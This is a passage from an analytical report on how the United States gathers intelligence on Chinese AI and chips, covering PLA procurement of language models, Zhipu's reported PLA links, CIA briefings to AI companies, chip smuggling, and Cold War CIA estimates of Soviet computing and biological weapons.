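A request can also reveal more than its author intended. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025. It wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 GB, which fits on two H100s with 80 GB each, so the laboratory may have wanted sixteen to retrain the models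 or run many copies. DeepSeek's best-known 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Llama, made by the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained further. If the laboratory meant that model, a foreign government could download and test the same weights, but its copy would lack any military data the laboratory had added.

In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a network on which people practise attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases for a cyber range. The unit may have advertised again after failing to buy one, or another unit may have copied the wording. The notices may therefore refer to one range or two, and neither shows that a range was built. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the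 PLA had used DeepSeek.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, which is a stronger claim than such documents can support. They acknowledge in the same article that the documents don't justify comprehensive claims about adoption.

### Papers, patents and parades

Researchers who publish have to explain what is new in their work, so papers and patents often describe methods in more detail than purchase notices do. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence work. This is better evidence of distillation than a resemblance between two finished models, because the researchers described it themselves. But researchers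 can publish or patent a method that no military unit has used. The PLA may also classify methods that work well enough to matter in a war, so the published work could be the less important part.

Armies also display their equipment. China's parade in September 2025 prominently featured uncrewed land, underwater and air vehicles, including combat aircraft that fly themselves alongside crewed jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. An engineer can estimate an aircraft's size and recognise some of its sensors from photographs, but can't see its software.

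Exercises are more informative because the equipment has to operate, sometimes within range of foreign ships and aircraft that can record its radio signals. A drone that keeps manoeuvring after its radio link goes silent is probably flying itself, though it may only be following a preloaded route. Armies also rehearse their exercises and choose which footage to release.

### Drones recovered in Ukraine

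China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so foreign laboratories have had few chances to examine its weapons after use. The war in Ukraine has produced far more wreckage, mostly of Russian equipment. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carried a Chinese minicomputer called the Leetop A203. The minicomputer was built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computing module sold for robots and cameras. The agency said the drone could find and select targets by itself. Because the drone had only one satellite-navigation module, the agency thought it probably navigated by comparing camera pictures with stored images of the ground. That would let it keep flying when Ukrainian jamming blocked satellite signals.

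Investigators can identify a drone's Jetson module from its markings and circuit board. Its presence means the drone had enough computing power to recognise images on board, but doesn't reveal which algorithm the drone ran, because many civilian products use the same module. To learn that, investigators need the drone's storage, which may be smashed, encrypted or blank. With a readable copy, engineers can run the software on recorded video and see what it marks as a target.

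Even a perfect copy of a drone's software can go out of date, because an army that loses one drone can update the others. The new version may recognise different vehicles or ignore a decoy that fooled the old one. The code also may not show when a human has to approve an attack, because the same program can run with or without that requirement, depending on a setting that commanders can change.

If a captured drone still works, engineers can test how it handles jamming by cutting off its radio link and satellite signal in a shielded room. Predicting how often it would hit a moving vehicle through smoke is harder. Recovered drones are also an unrepresentative sample, because the attack drones that worked best blew up on their targets.

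### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China covers the links between Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the PLA Cyberspace Force in an annex of no more than a page. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

The committees state as fact that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, they infer with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. The bureau's duties, which the committees understand to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage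 and electronic warfare, make the visits more worrying. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

They could have come to buy a model, to get help adapting one, or to talk about security flaws that Zhipu's models had found. They could have downloaded GLM-5.3 and run it without Zhipu's help, so any working relationship probably involves something beyond the public weights, such as technical support or an unreleased model. Some part of the PLA sought GLM models for an office network in October 2024, according to a military notice. But the committees presented the purchase records separately from the visits, and the notice doesn't show that the 1st Bureau was a customer.

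Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, also described an older connection: four of Zhipu's founders had worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This makes a channel more plausible, but it doesn't show what the Cyberspace Force runs on its computers today.

The committees' classified annex may contain the evidence behind the claim about the visits, or it may deal with something else. Members of Congress who have read it may have good reason to be more confident than the public evidence allows, but readers without access can't count the annex as further evidence against Zhipu.

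### How widely does China put AI to use?

In September 2023 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI. Delaney reported his argument in *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*. Ding said that China lagged far behind America in adopting comparable technologies, such as cloud computing and industrial software. A few excellent laboratories can produce a leading model, but thousands of organisations have to change how they work before a country benefits much from it. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes obstacles to military AI that Chinese defence experts have themselves written about.

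McFaul and Bresnick take the opposing view, at least for the armed forces. They have "little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI, citing the wide range of tasks in its requests and its access to civilian technology. Open-weight models also weaken Ding's comparison with cloud computing, because a unit can download one and run it on its own isolated network without an outside provider. The unit still needs secure servers, usable data and trained people. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But the same weaknesses may keep officers from noticing when the software is wrong.

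Evidence since 2023 shows that the PLA is experimenting widely, and with newer suppliers than its traditional ones. This doesn't refute Ding, whose claim was about how widely China uses technology rather than how many projects it starts. None of the procurement studies measures what share of PLA units routinely use AI, or compares it with the share in the American forces. Repeat orders from the same unit, maintenance contracts and operator training courses would be better evidence of use than first requests.

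Ding's comparison may also be out of date. On the day of the testimony, Gina Raimondo told a House committee that the United States had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. By early 2025, SMIC was making 20,000 wafers of these chips a month, according to CSIS's sources. Military use of AI could have spread as quickly, though probably in offices and hospitals before command posts. In July 2026 the PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and check their quality, work in which staff can catch many of the mistakes before they cause harm.

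## What do intelligence agencies add, and what holds them back?

Much of what outsiders can't learn about Chinese AI is everyday knowledge to somebody in China. Managers at SMIC know what share of their AI dies work, and the visitors linked to the PLA's Cyberspace Force know why they went to Zhipu. Intelligence agencies try to get this information by recruiting people who have it, intercepting their messages or breaking into their computers.

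### What secret collection can obtain

Outside estimates of SMIC's yield on AI dies differ by a factor of two, and a single internal production report would show the actual yield for the month it covered. Huawei has announced launch dates for its chips through 2028, but an agency that saw its memory orders would know how many chips it expects to build.

An agency with a developer's internal test results could work out how far the developer's best unreleased model is ahead of the one on sale, which nobody can do by testing public models. If the agency also knew when the next large training run would finish, the government might have months of warning.

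Intentions are harder to learn. When China turned down Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, McGuire took it for a bargaining tactic, but China may have actually decided to do without American chips. Only a few officials in Beijing could have known which, and they may not have made up their minds. An agent can accurately report what ministers said at a meeting and still forecast poorly, because the ministers may change their plans.

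Stolen documents can be wrong too. A chipmaker that depends on subsidies has a reason to overstate its yield to its own government, so an intercepted report to a ministry could be genuine but false. Analysts can check such reports against public evidence. For example, a stolen report that put SMIC's yield on AI dies at 80 per cent would imply a yield of about 96 per cent on its much smaller phone dies, assuming random defects. CSIS's sources put the phone-die yield at 50 to 70 per cent, so an analyst would have good reason to doubt the report.

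A stolen chip manufacturing recipe is of little use without a factory, but stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto enough chips. An agency that only wants to know how good a rival's model is may therefore end up with weights that an American company could use.

### What Washington has told its agencies to do

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies. The CIA recruits foreign sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite pictures. The FBI looks for foreign spies inside the country. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), writes the agencies' joint assessments.

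In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that these agencies collect more scientific and technical intelligence and greatly improve their analysts' technical skills. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter of its final report, also proposed an "Emerging Technology Collection Executive" in the National Intelligence Council to coordinate the work. But most of the chapter was about how the agencies should use AI themselves, for instance by having software process all incoming data before a human analyst saw it. The commission wanted them to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

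The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt more directly with foreign AI. It called on the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices to gather and share intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects that might affect national security. It asked the Defense Department and ODNI to keep comparing how far American and rival security forces had adopted AI, a comparison that none of the public studies of Chinese military purchases can make. It also called on the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls.

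Congress instructs the intelligence agencies through a yearly Intelligence Authorization Act. The act for 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. One section requires the NSA to issue guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by other states, according to *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by Carahsoft, a firm that sells technology to the government. The guidance concerns what China might learn about American AI, and does little to improve what the United States knows about Chinese AI.

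The bills for 2027 have a similar balance. The House version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and clarify how they fund open-source intelligence work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the House bill would also fund wider access to the most advanced AI models for collection and cyber operations. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would set up a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department to protect the department from foreign spies. A summary from Senator Warner's office (2026) lists more money for recruiting intelligence officers and collecting intelligence on American adversaries.

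Outsiders can't tell from the public text how much of that money would go towards Chinese AI, or even whether Chinese AI is a priority. The budget figures are in a classified annex, which any senator may read, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. It released V3, with a detailed paper, in late December and the finished reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

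The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists what American analysts could have known beforehand. Chinese journalists had written admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, describing its ambition to build artificial general intelligence and even the size of its new office, 1,950 square metres. SemiAnalysis had published several pieces on DeepSeek's models, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot in autumn 2024. Yet senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading American AI developers, said that DeepSeek had surprised them.

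Part of the surprise was that a Chinese company had come so close to the best American models using new methods of its own. The cost also surprised people, because many took DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for the whole cost of building V3. An analyst who had read the paper in December could have warned officials against this mistake.

Anyone could download DeepSeek's V3 and test how good it was, but the agencies might have needed a spy to learn how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek had, whether it had obtained any illegally, or when it would release R1. BIS would have wanted to know about the chips in particular. The agencies may have known some of this, but outsiders can't tell because their reporting from that period is still classified.

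The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had done some initial research but had given no warning of what DeepSeek's work meant. That is plausible, but the surprise is weak evidence for it, because officials who had overlooked a warning would also say they were surprised. Many engineers at American AI companies were surprised too, even though they could understand the V3 paper the day it came out, so a lack of technical skill can't be the whole explanation. The public record fits a failure of attention better than a failure of collection. The information was available, but too few people thought a small Chinese company was worth much of their time.

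The signs are also easier to recognise in hindsight. The article suggests analysts could have started with Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan ($34.2 million) a year towards computing costs. But that would have led them to every subsidised developer in the city. Suppose that 200 Chinese companies were building AI models and 10 would turn out to be important. If signs such as local subsidies and admiring profiles picked out 90 per cent of the important companies and 20 per cent of the others, analysts would have had a list of 47 companies, only 9 of them important. Testing each company's models would have shortened the list much faster. CAISI has published such tests since September 2025, so another open-weight model as good as R1 is less likely to surprise Washington.

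### Analysts, priorities and clearances

The agencies don't publish how many machine-learning specialists they employ, so most of the evidence of a shortage comes from people who recommend hiring more. The 2021 commission warned that none of its proposals would work without substantial reform of security clearances, the background checks required to see secrets. The agencies also generally hire only American citizens, which excludes many researchers at American AI laboratories. AI companies also pay far more than the government.

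Analysts could make up for some of this by asking outside engineers. But according to The Cipher Brief, they must pass onerous reviews before contacting American companies directly, because the agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". The article argues that these restrictions made more sense when companies had less to teach the agencies about technology. It proposes regular, mostly unclassified exchanges.

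Another obstacle was that, at the time of the DeepSeek surprise, agencies still devoted most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats rather than economic competition, the article says. DeepSeek, a hedge fund offshoot with no obvious connection to weapons, would have been easy to treat as a low priority. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that the agency had widened its spying on China. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile account in Chinese state media, reports that Ellis considered information held by Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies to be legitimate intelligence. But this change may take years to produce results, because officers have to find and recruit people inside those companies.

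Even when an agency has the answer, the officials who need it may not be able to see it. Agencies decide what to collect partly based on "requirements", questions that government departments submit and rank. The Cipher Brief recommends that more BIS staff hold clearances so they can help set these requirements, and that the Commerce Department enlarge its intelligence office. It doesn't say how many BIS staff already have clearances, and there is little public evidence on this.

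BIS can also get intelligence indirectly through the Defense, State and Energy departments, which review export licence applications with it and each have their own intelligence staff. But a licensing officer without a clearance may hear that another department objects to a sale but not why, and so can't judge how strong the evidence is. BIS also can't easily tell an exporter why it refused a licence if the reason is classified.

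Access to secrets doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. American officials who could see classified reporting went from Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 to a forecast of a few million 910Cs for 2026. They seem to have left a memory shortage out of the second figure, although SemiAnalysis had already described it publicly.

The speed of change is a bigger problem for algorithms than for chips. R1 came out less than a month after V3. If several agencies have to agree on every sentence of an assessment, it may be out of date by the time officials read it. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, so a good account of SMIC's machines could stay useful much longer.

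### The CIA's briefings to AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had begun sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis on Chinese AI with leading American AI companies. One current and two former officials confirmed this, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). One of the former officials said the CIA had created a new unit to do it. A current and a former official said the recipients were the main developers of language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

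The newspaper couldn't confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies declined or didn't reply. The current official said Congress knew about the arrangement. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) adds that the briefings cover where China is advancing or struggling in AI and which American technologies its spies are trying to get.

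How big a change this is depends on those missing details. American agencies have long briefed companies on cyber threats, often disguising how they learned of them, so telling OpenAI which of its secrets Chinese spies want would be nothing new. Telling it that a Chinese competitor has spent six months on a method without success could save it from making the same mistake. If the CIA gave OpenAI a Chinese method that worked, that would be ordinary industrial espionage.

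The United States has officially opposed industrial espionage for decades. Presidents and CIA directors held that spy agencies exist to protect national security, and that giving stolen secrets to chosen companies would distort the market. Barack Obama put the rule in writing in 2014, after failing to persuade China to stop its industrial espionage. In his 2022 order on electronic surveillance, Joe Biden repeated that collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage "is not a legitimate objective."

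The CIA wouldn't tell the Post how the briefings fit with Biden's order, but its lawyers could make several arguments. The order restricts the purposes for which agencies collect information, but allows them to collect trade secrets to protect national security. If the CIA gathered the material to inform the president, passing it on later might not break the letter of the rule. The order also covers only signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and not reports from human sources. But if the government accepted all these arguments, the rule would do little to stop agencies from favouring particular companies.

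Supporters of changing the rule argue that it puts American companies at a disadvantage, because Chinese spies have for years passed stolen American technology to Chinese companies. American officials allege that the thefts include data on the F-35 fighter, microchip secrets and genetically modified corn seeds. Some allies, including France and Israel, have reportedly spied on American companies too. Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026) describes an October essay in Foreign Affairs in which David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, called for scrapping the ban on economic espionage entirely.

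The CIA set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors. But those contractors were designing aircraft and missiles for the government. OpenAI and Google sell mostly to businesses and the public, and they compete with smaller American developers that don't seem to get the briefings.

The briefings could also help the CIA if the companies' engineers told it whether a reported Chinese advance made technical sense, but the public accounts describe information going only to the companies. Sharing intelligence also puts sources at risk. If an American developer suddenly dropped a line of research that had just failed at a Chinese company, investigators in Beijing might ask who had known about it.

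China objected the day after the Post's report. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China was "gravely concerned" and accused American agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets and treating competition as a security issue. She said this undermined fair competition and that China would protect its companies' rights. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported that China had also reacted angrily to Ellis's remarks in September, ahead of a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders.

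### What China collects

China collects much of its information on foreign technology without spying. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956, is part of a large state system that gathers foreign research and passes it to officials, scientists and companies. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET argued in 2021 that open sources are China's first resort for intelligence, whereas American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. For AI, such a system can draw on research papers, patents, open-source software, job advertisements and company accounts. As leading American developers publish less about their methods, China will learn less about those methods from open sources and have more reason to steal them.

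According to the New York Times, China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, has a working group on advanced chips. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on serving and former security officials from Asia, Europe and the United States. They said the group had helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips for at least two years and collected intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026) says the group reports directly to the minister, Chen Yixin.

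Chen's own writing gives the account some support. In a Communist Party journal in April 2026, he called for a deeper "anti-blockade" struggle to obtain key technologies that China could not get by buying or asking for them. The article shows that the ministry regards foreign technology controls as its business, though it isn't evidence of smuggling.

范 (2026) points out in *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈* that no court has found that the ministry was involved in smuggling chips, and that the Justice Department's public documents on the subject don't name it. In a case announced in March 2026, prosecutors alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer as a front for Chinese customers. They alleged that at least $510 million of the servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the smugglers used thousands of dummy servers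 to deceive inspectors. Smugglers could make a great deal of money from a scheme like this without a spy agency's help.

China's spies are also interested in companies that develop AI models. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

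### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, has reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and is under investigation for possible breaches of American export controls.

China called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication". Alice Huang did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions about the ministry's chip campaign. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December that he had given her no sensitive information about Nvidia or its chips, though he admitted leaving her alone with his phone and laptop (Davis, 2026, *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal is too big*).

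American officials have been more cautious than the headlines. The Justice Department said in November that it had not concluded Alice Huang was a spy. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) describes, from press reports, a classified briefing that intelligence officials gave congressional staff later that month. The officials did not dispute that she had gathered information for China, but said there was no evidence that the ministry had directed her to start the affair. They also did not believe she had passed on any "intelligence of significance".

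The same officials reportedly described Kang Wei, a businessman believed to be her husband, as a more important figure and a Chinese intelligence asset who was often in touch with the ministry. Kang had known Jensen Huang for more than ten years and had built a network of data centres in China.

Some officials consider Alice Huang a spy, while others see her ties to Chinese intelligence as more circumstantial. Both views could fit the same facts, because people can supply information without realising who it is for. The researcher Alex Joske told the Times that the ministry is skilled at using business as cover and sometimes doesn't tell people they are working for it.

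Asked on 5 December about her work with Chinese intelligence, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that any Chinese national is subject to laws requiring them to share information with the government. Raw Story's *Trump's spy chief undercuts White House with blunt verdict* (2026) took this as all but confirming Beijing's role. Clarke (2026), a specialist in Chinese law, argues in a rebuttal, *No, New York Times*, that Ratcliffe confirmed nothing about her, since his statement applies to every Chinese citizen.

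Clarke also explains that China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. It sets no specific penalty for refusing, though it allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing that work. Clarke thinks the wording matters little in practice, because the state can threaten people with or without a legal basis. The law is therefore a good reason for American companies to be careful about what they share, but it can't help anyone identify who is spying.

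Stronger evidence may exist, because the briefing for congressional staff left out the agencies' most sensitive information. It also left out a classified memo on the relationship, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had supervised the writing of, and the staff had to ask for a copy. Ratcliffe said several American agencies had tracked Alice Huang's contacts, yet Jensen Huang reportedly kept his security clearance until some days after he first resigned. The agencies had information about the risk while he still had access to American secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether they had too little evidence to act or were slow to pass on what they knew.

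## How accurate was Western intelligence on Soviet computing?

American agencies' reports on Chinese chips are still secret, but many of the CIA's Cold War reports on Soviet computers are now public. Readers can compare the CIA's estimates with evidence that came out after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but only roughly, because the CIA removed passages before releasing the reports and the later evidence covers only some of the estimates.

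### Counting Soviet computers

The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with about 16,000 in the United States. It put total production from 1955 to 1969 at 5,200 in the USSR and 90,000 in the United States. Analysts estimated the output of each Soviet model from fragmentary production reports or from known installations, whichever gave the higher number. They filled the gaps using estimates of factory capacity and of when production had started and stopped. They had traced 1,220 individual machines, about a fifth of the estimated Soviet total.

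At least two of these estimates seem to have been far too high. The CIA thought the Soviets had built 460 early computers called Ural-1s, but the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Electronic Digital Computers URAL-1* gives 183. For the Ural-2, the CIA estimated 400 and the museum gives 139. The same factory in Penza made both models, so they don't show that the CIA overcounted everything. But its method made overcounting likely. Known installations give a safe minimum, but because the CIA took the higher number, it would always use a production report's figure if that figure was exaggerated.

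The mistake hardly affected the CIA's conclusion. With both figures corrected, American production was 19 times Soviet production instead of 17. If the CIA overcounted every model as badly as it did the Urals, the true ratio was about 46.

By 1985 the CIA was expressing the gap in years. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gave these estimates:

| Technology | Estimated Soviet lag |
|---|---|
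| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

The hardware estimates generally compare when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. Even a few working machines counted as a delivery, and the CIA thought that allowing for quantity and quality would add several years to the Soviet lag. It suspected that the Soviets made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-Communist world, which shipped over 60 million in 1983.

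Many of the sources were ordinary ones, such as Soviet catalogues, technical articles, export brochures, émigrés and trade fairs. In 1983 the Soviets exhibited a scale model of a new mainframe in Budapest, and a non-working minicomputer appeared in Leipzig. The CIA warned that nobody had checked the published specifications of the current Soviet mainframes on an actual machine, and that they were probably too optimistic. Catalogues could also be misleading. Soviet literature called the K555 chip family a microprocessor in 1977, but a 1984 catalogue matched it to an American family that contained no microprocessors.

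Later evidence suggests that the Soviets were even further behind. Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had no supercomputer of their own making. This is one man's rough estimate, but it is well above most of the CIA's figures for 1985. It is closer to a 1983 American intelligence estimate, the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, which put the Soviets up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

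In 1985 the CIA expected that the Soviets would probably build a supercomputer within three years, which was too generous if Sagdeev is right. But its more important forecast, that they would fall further behind during the 1980s, fits his account. People in Moscow seem to have agreed. In *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, Janouch retells a Moscow joke in which visiting Japanese experts say they used to think the Soviets were 15 or 20 years behind but now realise that it is "forever".

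In September 1985, the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, gave the American public a more alarming account. His paper, copies of which Gates (1985) sent out with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, reported that the Soviets had narrowed the West's lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. Six months earlier, the CIA's secret report had predicted that the West's lead in computing would grow by one to three years by 1986. Both could be right, since Weinberger's paper described past changes and the CIA was making a forecast. But Weinberger wanted contractors and allies to guard their technology more carefully, and a shrinking lead strengthened his case.

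### Copies of American chips and computers

Soviet chips were easier to assess because so many were based on American ones. The CIA identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor and matched many of them to American products, most of which were four to seven years older. In the clearest case, the Soviets modified Intel's 8080A and copied even its part number, calling their version the KR580IK80A.

Soviet engineers had adapted the American designs to their own manufacturing processes, so the copies weren't exact. An American company's examination of a K587 chip after 1978 showed that they could also design chips themselves. Many Soviet processors were "bit-slice" designs, which split the work among several simple chips instead of putting it all on one. Western companies avoided using the most common type of transistor in such designs because the combination was inefficient, so the CIA inferred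 that Soviet factories had trouble making more complicated chips.

The Soviets copied whole computers too. In the mid-1960s they decided to base a new family of mainframes, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360. They hoped to save development time and use IBM's programs, then the largest collection in the world. The CIA concluded in 1971 that copying might solve the design problem but that the Soviets still lacked the means to mass-produce the machines. It thought they might have a suitable computer by 1975 if they could buy Western equipment and know-how.

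The first Ryads arrived somewhat sooner than that, about seven years after IBM's originals. The second generation, based on IBM's System/370, was seven to eight years behind its model. Copying had let the Soviets keep pace with IBM but not catch up. It also made the lag unusually easy for Western analysts to measure, because they knew when IBM had delivered each machine and released each program. By 1985 the Soviet bloc seemed to be using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978.

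Buying a factory didn't guarantee production either. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a plant it had built for the Soviets in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory. The plant was designed to produce 120 million bits a year, but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. One explanation given was the poor quality of Soviet metals. An analyst who knew of the sale and assumed the plant ran at capacity would have overestimated its output by a factor of more than 20.

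Software was much easier to copy than chips. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor, while a novice could start copying a program immediately.

### What the Farewell documents revealed

By 1971 the CIA knew that the Soviets were trying hard to buy Western electronics technology, but not how much they were stealing. In 1970 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had set up Directorate T to collect scientific and technical secrets. Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House, recalls that a few officials suspected a coordinated campaign. They had noticed, for instance, that a Soviet visitor to Boeing had put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. When they asked the people who set intelligence priorities for help, they got answers such as "no evidence" and "no requirements and no interest".

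The evidence came from a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. Vetrov evaluated what Directorate T collected, and he photographed about 4,000 documents. They named more than 200 officers working abroad and listed the technologies the Soviets had obtained and those they still wanted. France told the United States about him in July 1981.

The 1985 public paper doesn't name Vetrov, but it describes such lists in detail. One entry was a request to the KGB for documents on three models of IBM's System/370. In another, the Soviets set aside 4.5 million roubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. They got the machine, and copying it saved them several hundred person-years of work. Between 1976 and 1980, they collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents. Some claims about the benefits come from Soviet managers,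 who had reason to exaggerate.

Weiss writes that Directorate T's collectors met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requirements, whereas the paper that Gates sent out says the Soviets met about a third each year. Both could be true if unmet requirements stayed on the list. If the Soviets met a third of the remaining requirements each year, they would have met about 70 per cent of the original ones after three years (1 − (2/3)³).

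The documents did more to change American estimates of how much Soviet engineers depended on the West than of how far behind they were. They also gave the CIA an opportunity to supply Soviet collectors with altered products that would pass inspection and fail later. Weiss says he proposed doing this, and that some of the faulty computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. An agency that relies on theft therefore has to consider that its rival may have planted what it stole.

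### The biological weapons programme

Western intelligence did worse with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which left far fewer public traces than the computer industry. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but within a few years it was building Biopreparat, a huge secret research organisation, under the cover of civilian work (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). From outside, a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

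In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news got out. The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. As more reports followed, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages collected that spring. Now that they knew what to look for, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site, and of a visit by the defence minister.

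By 1980 the CIA thought that anthrax had escaped from the military site, and called its evidence circumstantial but compelling. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the agency had asked for advice, was not convinced. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat. Other scientists pointed out that even a leak might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

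That October Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. He described a vast system developing genetically engineered germs. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990 and sent their first inspectors in January 1991, but the Soviets kept denying it. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in February 1992. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and changed his mind. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

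The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of running a large biological weapons programme but, according to Wampler and Blanton, understated the problem. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, and the United States learned the plant's full extent only after a team visited in 1995. American agencies also overstated the threat at least once. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused the Soviets of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia, but investigators later found the charge unsubstantiated.

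Soviet officials also deceived each other. Hoffman describes a May 1990 memo in which Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, gave Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme.

The Soviets may also have been misled about the United States. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a book on the subject, describes an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s. The campaign falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme, and may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never given up such weapons. The book's information came more from interviews than from declassified records, and an unknown number of American reports are still secret, so the agencies may have known more at the time than the public record suggests.

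### Which methods worked

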